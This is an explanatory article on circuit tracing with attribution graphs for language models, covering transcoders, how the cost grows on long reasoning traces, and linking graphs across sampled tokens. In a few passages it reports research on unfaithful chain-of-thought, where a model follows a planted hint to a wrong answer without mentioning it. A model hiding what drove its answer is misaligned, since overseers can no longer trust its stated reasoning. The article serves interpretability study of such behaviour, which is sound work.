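# Circuit tracing for long reasoning traces and attention-mediated computation

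## What is an attribution graph, and how is one built?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a language model arrived at a particular piece of its output. It produces an attribution graph, a map of the internal features active on one input, with weighted arrows showing how each feature affects later features and the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reports that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even on prompts of tens of words, and that tracing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require a better method and better ways to interpret its results.

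### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream of that position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what layer ℓ does at position *t* in two lines:

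$$x^{\ell}_{\text{mid},t} = x^{\ell}_{t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(t)$$

$$x^{\ell+1}_{t} = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid},t} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}_{\text{mid},t})$$

Both steps only add to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Circuit tracing depends on being able to separate that sum into its terms.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so examining them one by one explains little.

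Attention heads move information between positions. McCormick (2025) describes a head as two independent processes. The query-key part, or QK circuit, compares the stream at the current position with the stream at each position up to and including it, and gives every pair a score. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The output-value part, or OV circuit, is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. If α is the attention weight, the head's output at position *t* is

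$$\text{attn}_h(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

With the weights α given, this is a linear function of the stream, so doubling the vector at position *s* doubles its contribution. The weights themselves are nonlinear in the stream, since each comes from multiplying two stream vectors together and exponentiating the result. The model also applies a nonlinear normalization before each attention or MLP layer, dividing the stream by a measure of its own size.

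The model multiplies the final stream vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Models generate reasoning traces in the same way. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can, in Anthropic's words, "think out loud" at length before giving a final answer. Each token of that thinking becomes input for predicting the next one, so a trace of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 successive predictions.

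### Transcoders

To draw a readable graph, researchers need units more interpretable than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide these. It is a network that reconstructs the activations at one place in the model from a small number of active features. An SAE describes what the model represents at that place, but not how the next MLP gets from one set of features to another, which a circuit has to explain.

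Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that this feature helps activate another feature after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether there are inputs where the surname feature fires and the later one stays off. A gradient taken through the original MLP can't answer these questions either, because the gradient changes from input to input.

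Their answer is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that learns to imitate the MLP: same input, same output. For an MLP input *x* it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in the encoder matrix fixes what makes it fire, and its column in the decoder matrix is the vector that it writes into the stream when it does. Training minimizes the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features at zero. The number of features far exceeds the width of the stream. In the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used on the Qwen-3 models, each layer has 163,840.

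Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. The sample is small, but there is no sign here that training on the MLP's input-output behavior makes features harder to interpret.

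Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the current form of attribution graphs, use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\,x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}$$

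Here *a* holds the feature activations, ŷ is the reconstructed MLP output, and JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The only difference from an ordinary, per-layer transcoder is the sum in the second line, which lets features from all layers up to ℓ contribute to the reconstruction at ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders. Models often re-amplify the same information layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder uses a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In their comparison, the average path from input token to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But if the original model does work through a chain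 of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, the CLT graph hides that chain.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for a CLT with two million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for five million features on the 9-billion version. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building these graphs, supports both kinds of transcoder, and the mathematics below is the same for either.

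### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction of it, while the attention layers run as usual. It only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using their largest CLT for that model, which had ten million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the cases. They left out easy tokens, those that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the overall match is better than this figure suggests. Still, errors compound because each layer passes a slightly wrong input to the next, and the transcoders soon operate on activations unlike any in their training data.

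A graph of this model could easily explain an answer that the original never gave. So the researchers build a more exact version for each prompt, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens, and then hold three sets of quantities fixed at their recorded values:

- the reconstruction errors, meaning the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position, which they add back in as constants
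- the attention pattern of every head
- the denominators of the normalization steps

On that one prompt, every activation and logit now exactly matches the original. The constants would be wrong on another prompt, which is why the model is called "local". Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They also warn that two models can agree on a prompt while using different mechanisms.

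These quantities are fixed to make the computation linear. A transformer is nonlinear in its MLPs, its attention softmax and its normalization. The transcoder replaces the MLP with an encoder that reads linearly from the residual stream and a decoder whose output is linear in the feature activations. When the attention pattern is constant, a head is a weighted sum of OV outputs, as in the formula above, and when the denominator is constant, normalization is division by a fixed number.

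The only nonlinearity left is the activation function on each feature. A feature's preactivation, the number its encoder outputs before that function is applied, is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. We can therefore calculate exactly how much feature A contributed to feature B on a given prompt in the local replacement model, with its attention patterns held fixed. How well the result applies to the original model has to be tested by experiment.

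### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph contains four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the input | Outgoing only |
| Feature | One active transcoder feature at one token position | Incoming and outgoing |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | Outgoing only |
| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Incoming only |

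Each feature appears in the graph once for each position where it is active. For the outputs, Hanna and colleagues include the most likely next tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten tokens.

An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source on this prompt times the linear weight from source to target. In the simplest case, two features of a per-layer transcoder at the same position with no attention involved, *w* is just the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. It measures how far what one feature writes lines up with what the other responds to. This number depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt.

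Most pairs of features have more than one route between them. The source feature's output can stay in the residual stream, or one or more heads in succession can carry it to another position. The residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while each head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by its attention weight for the two positions. The edge weight *w* is the sum over all these routes and, for a CLT feature, over all the layers the feature writes to. The sum excludes routes through other features, because the graph shows those as two or more consecutive edges.

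The same rule applies to edges from embedding and error nodes, except that the embedding or error vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector. For edges into a logit node, the token's unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average unembedding vector, so that an edge measures how much its source raises the token's logit relative to the average across the vocabulary.

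The software accounts for all the routes into a target at once by running one backward pass through the model, the same operation that computes gradients in training. It starts the pass with the target's encoder vector, placed where the target takes its input, and blocks the nonlinear parts of the model. The edge from each earlier node is the gradient that arrives there multiplied by that node's output. One backward pass gives every edge into one target, so the software repeats it for each target to complete the graph.

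Because everything between the nodes is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If the transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant. Nothing else is missing from the sum.

### A small example

In this example with invented numbers, a two-layer model receives the two-token prompt "Texas capital", and we want to explain why the logit for "Austin" is high at the second position. Three features are active: "Texas" (layer 1, position 1), "capital" (layer 1, position 2), and "say Austin" (layer 2, position 2). The model's only attention head is in layer 2. From position 2, it attends to position 1 with weight 0.8 and to position 2 with weight 0.2. We leave out biases, set the normalization denominators to one, and assume the transcoders reconstruct the MLPs perfectly, so the errors are zero.

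In layer 1 each feature has a single input. The embedding of "Texas" has a dot product of 2.0 with the encoder vector of the "Texas" feature, so the edge is 2.0, and so is the feature's activation. The same calculation gives 1.5 for "capital". The remaining edges are these:

| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | "say Austin" | 2.0 × (0.8 × 1.0) | 1.6 |
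| "capital" feature | "say Austin" | 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Token "Texas" | "say Austin" | 1 × (0.8 × 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Token "capital" | "say Austin" | 1 × (−0.1) | −0.1 |
| **Sum** | **"say Austin"** | | **2.8** |
| "say Austin" feature | Logit "Austin" | 2.8 × 1.5 | 4.2 |
| "Texas" feature | Logit "Austin" | 2.0 × (0.8 × 0.5) | 0.8 |
| "capital" feature | Logit "Austin" | 1.5 × 0.4 | 0.6 |
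| Token "Texas" | Logit "Austin" | 1 × (0.8 × 0.25) | 0.2 |
| Token "capital" | Logit "Austin" | 1 × (−0.8) | −0.8 |
| **Sum** | **Logit "Austin"** | | **5.0** |

In the first row, the "Texas" feature is at position 1 and can reach position 2 only through the head. After the OV matrix is applied, its decoder vector has a dot product of 1.0 with the encoder vector of "say Austin", and the head multiplies that by 0.8. The "capital" feature is already at position 2 and has two routes, one directly along the residual stream (0.5) and one through the head attending to its own position (0.2 × 0.5). The four edges sum to 2.8. The sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation of "say Austin" is also 2.8. If the sum had been negative, "say Austin" would have been inactive and absent from the graph.

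The contribution of a longer path is found by multiplication. The "Texas" feature adds 0.8 to the logit directly. It also supplies 1.6 of the activation of "say Austin", which connects to the logit with a weight of 1.5, so this path adds 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4. In total, "Texas" contributes 3.2 of the logit's 5.0. If a transcoder had missed part of an MLP's output in layer 1, the table would have another row for an error node. That contribution couldn't be traced further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

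The same arithmetic applies to real graphs, which have around a hundred active features per token position and up to millions of edges, even on short prompts. Researchers prune the weak edges and group features with similar roles into supernodes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it on that model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that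 the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. However, the example was chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This construction has two limits. First, each graph explains only one output position. Its logit nodes are all candidates for the same next token, and it takes every earlier token, whether typed by a person or generated by the model, as a given embedding. Second, the graph treats attention patterns as constants. In the toy graph, the attention weight of 0.8 is a factor in four of the eleven edges, including the one from "Texas" to "say Austin", but no edge leads into it.

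## Why do graphs become unmanageable on thousands of reasoning tokens?

An attribution graph explains one output token but has to cover every preceding token. This is manageable for a 50-token prompt, but near the end of a long reasoning trace, the graph covers thousands of positions, each with its own active features. Most of the graph's resource requirements grow faster than the length of the trace.

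### How each cost grows with length

The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The usual figure is about a hundred per position, but it varies with the model and the transcoder. The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained averaged 88 active features per position on the 18-layer research model and 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Edges grow with the square of the length, because an edge joins a pair of nodes. With *N* features there are *N*² ordered pairs. The source must lie in an earlier layer than the target, which rules out about half of the pairs, and at the same or an earlier position, which rules out about half of the rest. For a text of *T* tokens, that gives

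$$N \approx 100\,T, \qquad E \approx \frac{N^2}{4}$$

where *E* is the number of possible edges. The table works this out for three lengths. It is an illustration that assumes exactly 100 active features per token, not a set of measurements.

| | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Backward passes | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible edges | about 6 million | about 600 million | about 60 billion |
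| Dense 32-bit adjacency matrix | 100 MB | 10 GB | 1 TB |
| Operations to invert a matrix of that size (order *N*³) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

The adjacency matrix stores the edge weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A dense matrix uses four bytes for every pair, including pairs that can't have an edge. Storing only the possible edges would cut the terabyte to 250 GB, which is still three times the memory of an 80 GB data-centre GPU. The terabyte is also a low estimate. At Haiku's 235 features per token, a 5,000-token text has about 1.2 million active features and needs a 5.5 TB matrix, before adding an error node for every layer and position.

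Backward passes account for the main share of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues describe the total computation as linear in the number of active features, since each target node needs its own pass. That counts the passes, but each pass also gets longer because it runs back over all the positions before its target. Going from 50 tokens to 5,000 means 100 times as many passes, each over about 100 times as much text, so the work grows at least 10,000-fold. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) batch many targets into one pass. This uses the GPU more efficiently and saves a lot of time, but the arithmetic per target stays the same.

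Once you have computed the full graph for the last token of a trace, graphs for earlier tokens take little extra computation. Later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, so the full graph already contains all the edges between features that the earlier graphs need. Each earlier graph only requires new passes from its own logits, of which there are usually at most ten.

The last row of the table concerns influence scores, which researchers use to decide what to prune. An edge measures only a direct effect, and a feature may also affect the output through other features. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one, and call the resulting matrix *A*. The influence of every node on every other, over all paths, is then

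$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*A* holds the one-step paths, *A*² the two-step paths, and so on. In the toy example about Austin, the direct edge from the "Texas" feature makes up 0.12 of the input to the logit, and the path through "say Austin" adds 0.34, so the feature's influence on the logit is 0.46.

Inverting a general matrix takes on the order of *N*³ operations, so this step takes a million times as many operations at 5,000 tokens as at 50. The full inversion is avoidable because edges always run from earlier layers to later ones, so the series ends after about as many terms as the model has layers. Ranking nodes by their effect on the output also requires only the rows of *B* that belong to the logits. Computing those rows one term at a time takes about *N*² operations per term, but it still requires all of *A*, so the memory problem remains.

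### Measured time and memory

The tools are fast on short prompts. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a post about the website that hosts *circuit-tracer*, says a graph appears "a few seconds" after a user types in a prompt. The library is designed for models that fit on a single GPU. By default it keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk, so its memory use starts close to the model's own. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that the number of active features grows with input length, which slows attribution and makes the adjacency matrix "prohibitively large". Users can limit how many nodes the software traces.

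Users rely on that limit even for inputs far shorter than a reasoning trace. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) capped the graph at 7,500 feature nodes and used 16-bit numbers. Tracing a simple question about an image with Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, took them about 20 minutes on one H100. The image adds 256 tokens to the text, so the input is moderately long by the standards of circuit tracing.

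Each of the model's 34 layers has its own transcoder, which keeps up to 48 features active at a position. That allows as many as 1,632 active features per position, far more than the hundred or so in a CLT. The image tokens alone can have up to about 418,000, and the 7,500 nodes traced under the cap are less than 2% of that.

Yang and colleagues' figure works out to 0.16 seconds per node. At that rate, the 500,000 nodes in the illustration would take 22 hours. If the time per pass also grew in proportion to the length of the text, a single graph would take about two weeks, assuming memory didn't run out first. This rough extrapolation from one model and one setup suggests that a full graph of a long trace would take a great deal of computation but wouldn't be strictly impossible.

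*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, sets similar limits. It runs *circuit-tracer* on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a cap of 8,192 feature nodes and batches of 64 targets. It also skips prompts longer than 550 characters, which is under 150 tokens at roughly four characters per token. A reasoning model can easily write that much while restating the problem.

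Building a graph can also take tens of minutes outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image diffusion models and reports averages of 46 minutes per graph for one model and 23 for another on an 80 GB A100, an older data-centre GPU. These models have a different architecture, so I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers.

Better engineering can make tracing considerably faster. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing graphs automatically, reimplements a tracing method by Arora and colleagues with better batching and support for several GPUs. It traced 10,000 math examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per example. It can also split a larger model, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, across GPUs. These results are strong evidence that researchers can trace many inputs with little compute, but weaker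 evidence about long inputs, where quadratic scaling dominates.

Tan and colleagues traced the longest inputs, but their graphs don't break hidden states into features. They study why models fail on benchmarks, including GAIA2, a test for AI agents on which their inputs average 12,374 tokens. That is six times the default context length for Qwen3 models in TransformerLens, the library *circuit-tracer* runs on by default. Their method works backward layer by layer, dividing the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct one among the internal states that produced it. Each node in their graphs is the entire hidden state at one layer and position, where a transcoder graph would have dozens of separate features. They write that building a neuron-level graph of a long input all at once is "often computationally infeasible", and they leave the systematic use of finer graphs to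 future work.

So the longest inputs here have the coarsest graphs. A hidden-state graph can show that position 3,000 mattered at layer 12, but it doesn't separate the concepts the model represented there, and separating concepts is the main reason to use transcoders.

### The time it takes to read a graph

Even if the full graph exists, somebody still has to understand it. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture within one to two hours, though experiments to validate it take longer.

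Default pruning keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500. If those ratios held at 5,000 tokens, the pruned graph would have 50,000 nodes and 125 million edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that the ratios are sensitive to prompt length, so the real numbers could be quite different. At an assumed but plausible ten seconds per node, a 500-node graph takes 83 minutes to read. A 50,000-node graph, which explains one token, takes 139 hours, or about three and a half working weeks.

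Reading a graph for every token is not feasible. Even at an hour each, 5,000 graphs would take a full-time researcher two and a half years. This is one reason to trace only selected reasoning tokens, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does to get compact graphs of single sentences.

A long graph should be simpler than its node count suggests. Lindsey and colleagues often find the same feature "smeared" across many neighboring positions, with similar incoming and outgoing edges at each, so a reader could treat the copies as one. They also find that in many pruned graphs the earlier positions keep only nodes from early layers, while the final position has nodes from all layers. But researchers mostly group nodes by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering features on their decoder vectors or their edges,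 and no method produced all the groupings they needed.

### Limits that more computing power would not remove

Even with unlimited memory and AI systems to read the graphs, a lab could still end up without an explanation. The best evidence for this comes from short prompts, on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time. They give this estimate in their paper's introduction and say it is difficult to quantify precisely. It is their own judgment of prompts they picked themselves, so it shouldn't be read as a benchmark score. They also say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

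I expect the rate of useful graphs to be lower on long reasoning traces. If an answer depended on three earlier steps, each needing its own graph, and each graph had an independent one-in-four chance of being useful, all three would be useful only once in 64 attempts. The chances surely aren't independent, since the method suits some kinds of text better than others, but a long explanation still needs more useful graphs than a short one.

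One problem is error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect with two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the input tokens. In a representative comparison, a CLT graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph built with per-layer transcoders scores 0.78 and 0.37.

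The two completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement score is much lower for per-layer transcoders, probably because they produce longer paths and losses accumulate at each step. Their paths average 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3. A path that loses 20% of its influence to errors at each step keeps about 60% after 2.3 steps, while one that loses 22% per step keeps about 40% after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a separate comparison.

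The number of layers limits the length of a path within a single graph, whether the text has 50 tokens or 5,000, because each edge leads to a later layer. In a longer text, though, errors can enter at more positions. Paths get longer when researchers join the graphs of several generated tokens to follow a chain of reasoning, and the sampling between tokens then creates further problems. If, hypothetically, 61% of the influence survived in each graph, only about 8% would survive across five. This calculation treats all influence alike, while a researcher may only care about one strong path.

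A single missing feature can hide a mechanism. If the per-layer transcoders had missed one of the seven consecutive Copenhagen features, researchers couldn't have traced the path back past that point. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and consider it less of a risk with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

In another example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, in a request with scrambled letters and odd capitalization. The model refuses. Almost all of the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features related to refusal.

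Ameisen and colleagues think the transcoder did so badly on the scrambled request because the request was unlike typical prompts. Long reasoning traces may cause the same problem, since they contain many restarts, checks and half-finished calculations that are rare in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for the 18-layer model only on pretraining text, and the one for Haiku on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data. Yang and colleagues used text examples 2,048 tokens long, so a 5,000-token trace would extend well past the text positions their transcoders were trained on.

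This is still an inference, because the reconstruction errors that Ameisen and colleagues report, 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, are averages over ordinary data. An easy test would be to run a transcoder along a long trace and plot its error at each position, which doesn't require building a graph. If the error rose, the obvious next step would be to train the transcoder on reasoning traces.

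Even when the transcoder works well, a graph can also fail if the cause of an answer is spread over too many tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that reads evenly from 5,000 positions gives each a weight of 0.0002, compared with 0.8 for "Texas" in the toy example. Hundreds of tiny edges can together decide an answer even though none looks important alone.

Pruning works badly when influence is spread thinly across many tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens each supply 0.1% of the influence on the output. A rule that keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence has to keep 800 of them, which is too many to read. A rule that drops everything below a fixed threshold, like the one Tan and colleagues use, may drop all 1,000. Ameisen and colleagues report that a small subgraph typically accounts for most of the significant paths. That could also hold for long traces, for example when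 the model copies its answer from one earlier line. Pruning is harder when the answer depends on evidence accumulated over the whole trace.

We don't yet know how common such answers are. Tan and colleagues found that their attributions were informative for some benchmark failures but not others. Thinly spread causes would explain some of the uninformative cases, but so would the coarseness of the nodes they used.

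## Can tracing follow a cause through sampled tokens?

Even a complete and readable graph of a trace's last token leaves out many of the trace's causes, because it explains only one prediction. The sampler drew each earlier token from a separate prediction, so following a cause further back means tracing it through those sampling steps.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, write each step of generation as a draw from a distribution. In slightly simplified notation:

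$$x_t \sim P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1};\ \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and ∼ means that the sampler draws token $x_t$ with the probabilities on the right. Those probabilities change smoothly when an activation changes, but the token either stays the same or switches to a different one.

Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1. The sampler generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "7" if the number is below 0.9. If the number is 0.55, weakening one feature slightly might lower the threshold to 0.89, but the token would still be "7". The gradient of the token with respect to the feature is therefore zero, even though weakening the feature enough to bring the threshold below 0.55 would change the token to "8" and alter the text that every later prediction depends on.

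Removing the randomness doesn't help. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, the chosen token stays the same until another becomes more likely, and then it changes abruptly.

### The visible route and the hidden route

An early step can affect a later one through the visible token, which becomes part of the input, and through hidden activations, because attention heads at later positions read the residual stream at earlier positions directly. For example, while processing the equals sign in "12 − 5 =", a model may activate features for the number seven. Heads at later positions can read those features whatever token the sampler draws next.

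The number of layers limits the hidden route. An attention head in layer 10 reads what earlier positions contained on entering layer 10, so information that travels this way only moves up through the model. Later positions can't read the output of the last MLP, which affects them only by changing which token is sampled. The sampled token then enters the model at the bottom layer. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through visible tokens at some point.

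To build a graph of a finished trace, researchers run the model once over the whole text, which reproduces the activations from generation. Within the limits of frozen attention and error nodes, the graph for the last token traces the hidden route back through activations at earlier positions. It contains only the second half of the visible route, from a written token to the last token. The computation that produced the written token is missing because written tokens enter the graph as embedding nodes, which have no incoming edges.

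In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much the visible text alone can influence the answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each one, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and this rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

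The hint had been removed, so no attention head could read its activations, and the effect must have come through the words of the trace. But some of the rise would occur with any trace that ends in that answer, because its later sentences support it. "Wait", a word that often signals a change of course, appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces, which is better evidence that the hint biased the reasoning.

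### A three-step example

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers the question "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens, sells 5 pens and finds 2 more. How many pens does it have?" It writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. 7 + 2 = 9." Each number is one token. The table groups the direct contributions to two logits by the position they come from.

| Graph for | Contribution from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
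| "9" | Written "7" | 3.2 |
| "9" | Written "2" | 1.3 |
| "9" | "Seven" features at the second equals sign | 0.5 |
| "7" | Written "12" | 2.9 |
| "7" | Written "5" | 1.8 |
| "7" | Minus sign | 0.3 |

In the graph for "9", only the 0.5 from the equals sign leads back to the subtraction. The "seven" features at the equals sign have incoming edges from "12" and "5", so a reader can follow the hidden route. The other 4.5 ends at "7" and "2", tokens the model wrote itself. The graph shows that the model added 7 and 2 but not where the 7 came from. Finding the source of the 7 requires a second graph, with the logit for "7" as its target, and explaining "12" requires a third.

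The gap matters most when the model makes a mistake. If it had written "12 − 5 = 8. 8 + 2 = 10", the graph for "10" would show a correct addition. Only the graph for "8" could show what went wrong with the subtraction. Even that graph would explain only why the model gave "8" a probability of, say, 10%. Nothing inside the model explains why the sampler drew it.

Researchers can build a graph for any token in the trace. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* builds one for each reasoning step. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces a sampled "Wait" using sparse networks trained to capture what reasoning training changed in a model. The largest contributors were features that directly promote backtracking words. This result explains why "Wait" was likely, but not how writing it affected the answer.

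### Linking graphs across generated tokens

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by joining the graphs. It first builds a transcoder graph for the answer token and finds which earlier tokens contributed to it. It then builds a graph for each contributing token that the model generated, and repeats until only tokens from the question remain. Finally, it merges all the graphs. In the pen example, this would join "9" to "7", "7" to "12", and "12" to the numbers in the question.

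They traced Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in this way on an arithmetic problem with the answer 14. The merged graph connected the step numbers 1 to 4 in sequence and linked 30 and 28 to the question, from which the model had copied them. It attributed the "1" in "14" to the equals sign before it. That link is plausible, since a digit often follows an equals sign, but it reveals little about how the model worked out the answer.

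Dai and colleagues report that each sample took between half an hour and three hours on one H200 GPU, depending on the length of the reasoning. Their merged graph for a single trace records unweighted dependencies among tokens, so it can show that "7" depended on "12" but not how strongly.

Within one graph, multiplying the edge weights along a path gives the path's contribution, as in the Austin example. Adding weights across a sampled token is harder because the product no longer has that meaning. Raising the logit for "7" by one would increase its probability from 0.90 to about 0.96, but it wouldn't make the embedding of "7" any larger, because the token is either in the text or not.

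Walker and Ewetz get around this by not using features. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token or sentence affects a generated one. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores into each generated token add up to one, which makes each score a share of the credit. They then sum influence over all paths with the same series that Ameisen and colleagues use within a graph, but their paths run through written tokens.

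Suppose "9" gets 0.7 of its credit from the written "7" and 0.3 from the "2" in the question. That "7" gets 0.6 from "12" and 0.4 from the "5" in the question, and "12" gets half each from "3" and "4". Multiplying along the paths gives 0.30 for "2", 0.28 for "5", and 0.21 each for "3" and "4". A method that counts only direct influence from the question would credit "2" and miss the other three numbers.

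The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on word problems with irrelevant sentences added. Coverage was the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. Linking improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Linked attributions also did better in every test that deleted the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. This is good evidence that indirect paths matter. The absolute scores are less impressive, as the best average coverage was 0.635 and most were below 0.5.

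The shares are also somewhat artificial because they always add up to one, even if the sampler drew an unlikely token by chance, and because dropping negative scores hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made results worse. They describe the method as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

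*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that reason about images. It ranks a token by multiplying its influence on the chosen output by one plus the influence it receives, so a token ranks highly if it both receives evidence and passes it on.

Simple gradients are enough to draw a context-attribution graph. When Qwen3-1.7B is asked about the capital of the state where Dallas is located, gradient attribution and heavy pruning produce a sparse graph that looks like a reasoning path. Such graphs contain no internal features, so they can show that one written word depended on another, but not what the model represented in between.

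*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* connects its sentence-level circuits by their order in the text and the similarity of their representations. These links may be enough for a classifier, but they aren't evidence that one sentence caused another.

### Gradients over many sampled traces

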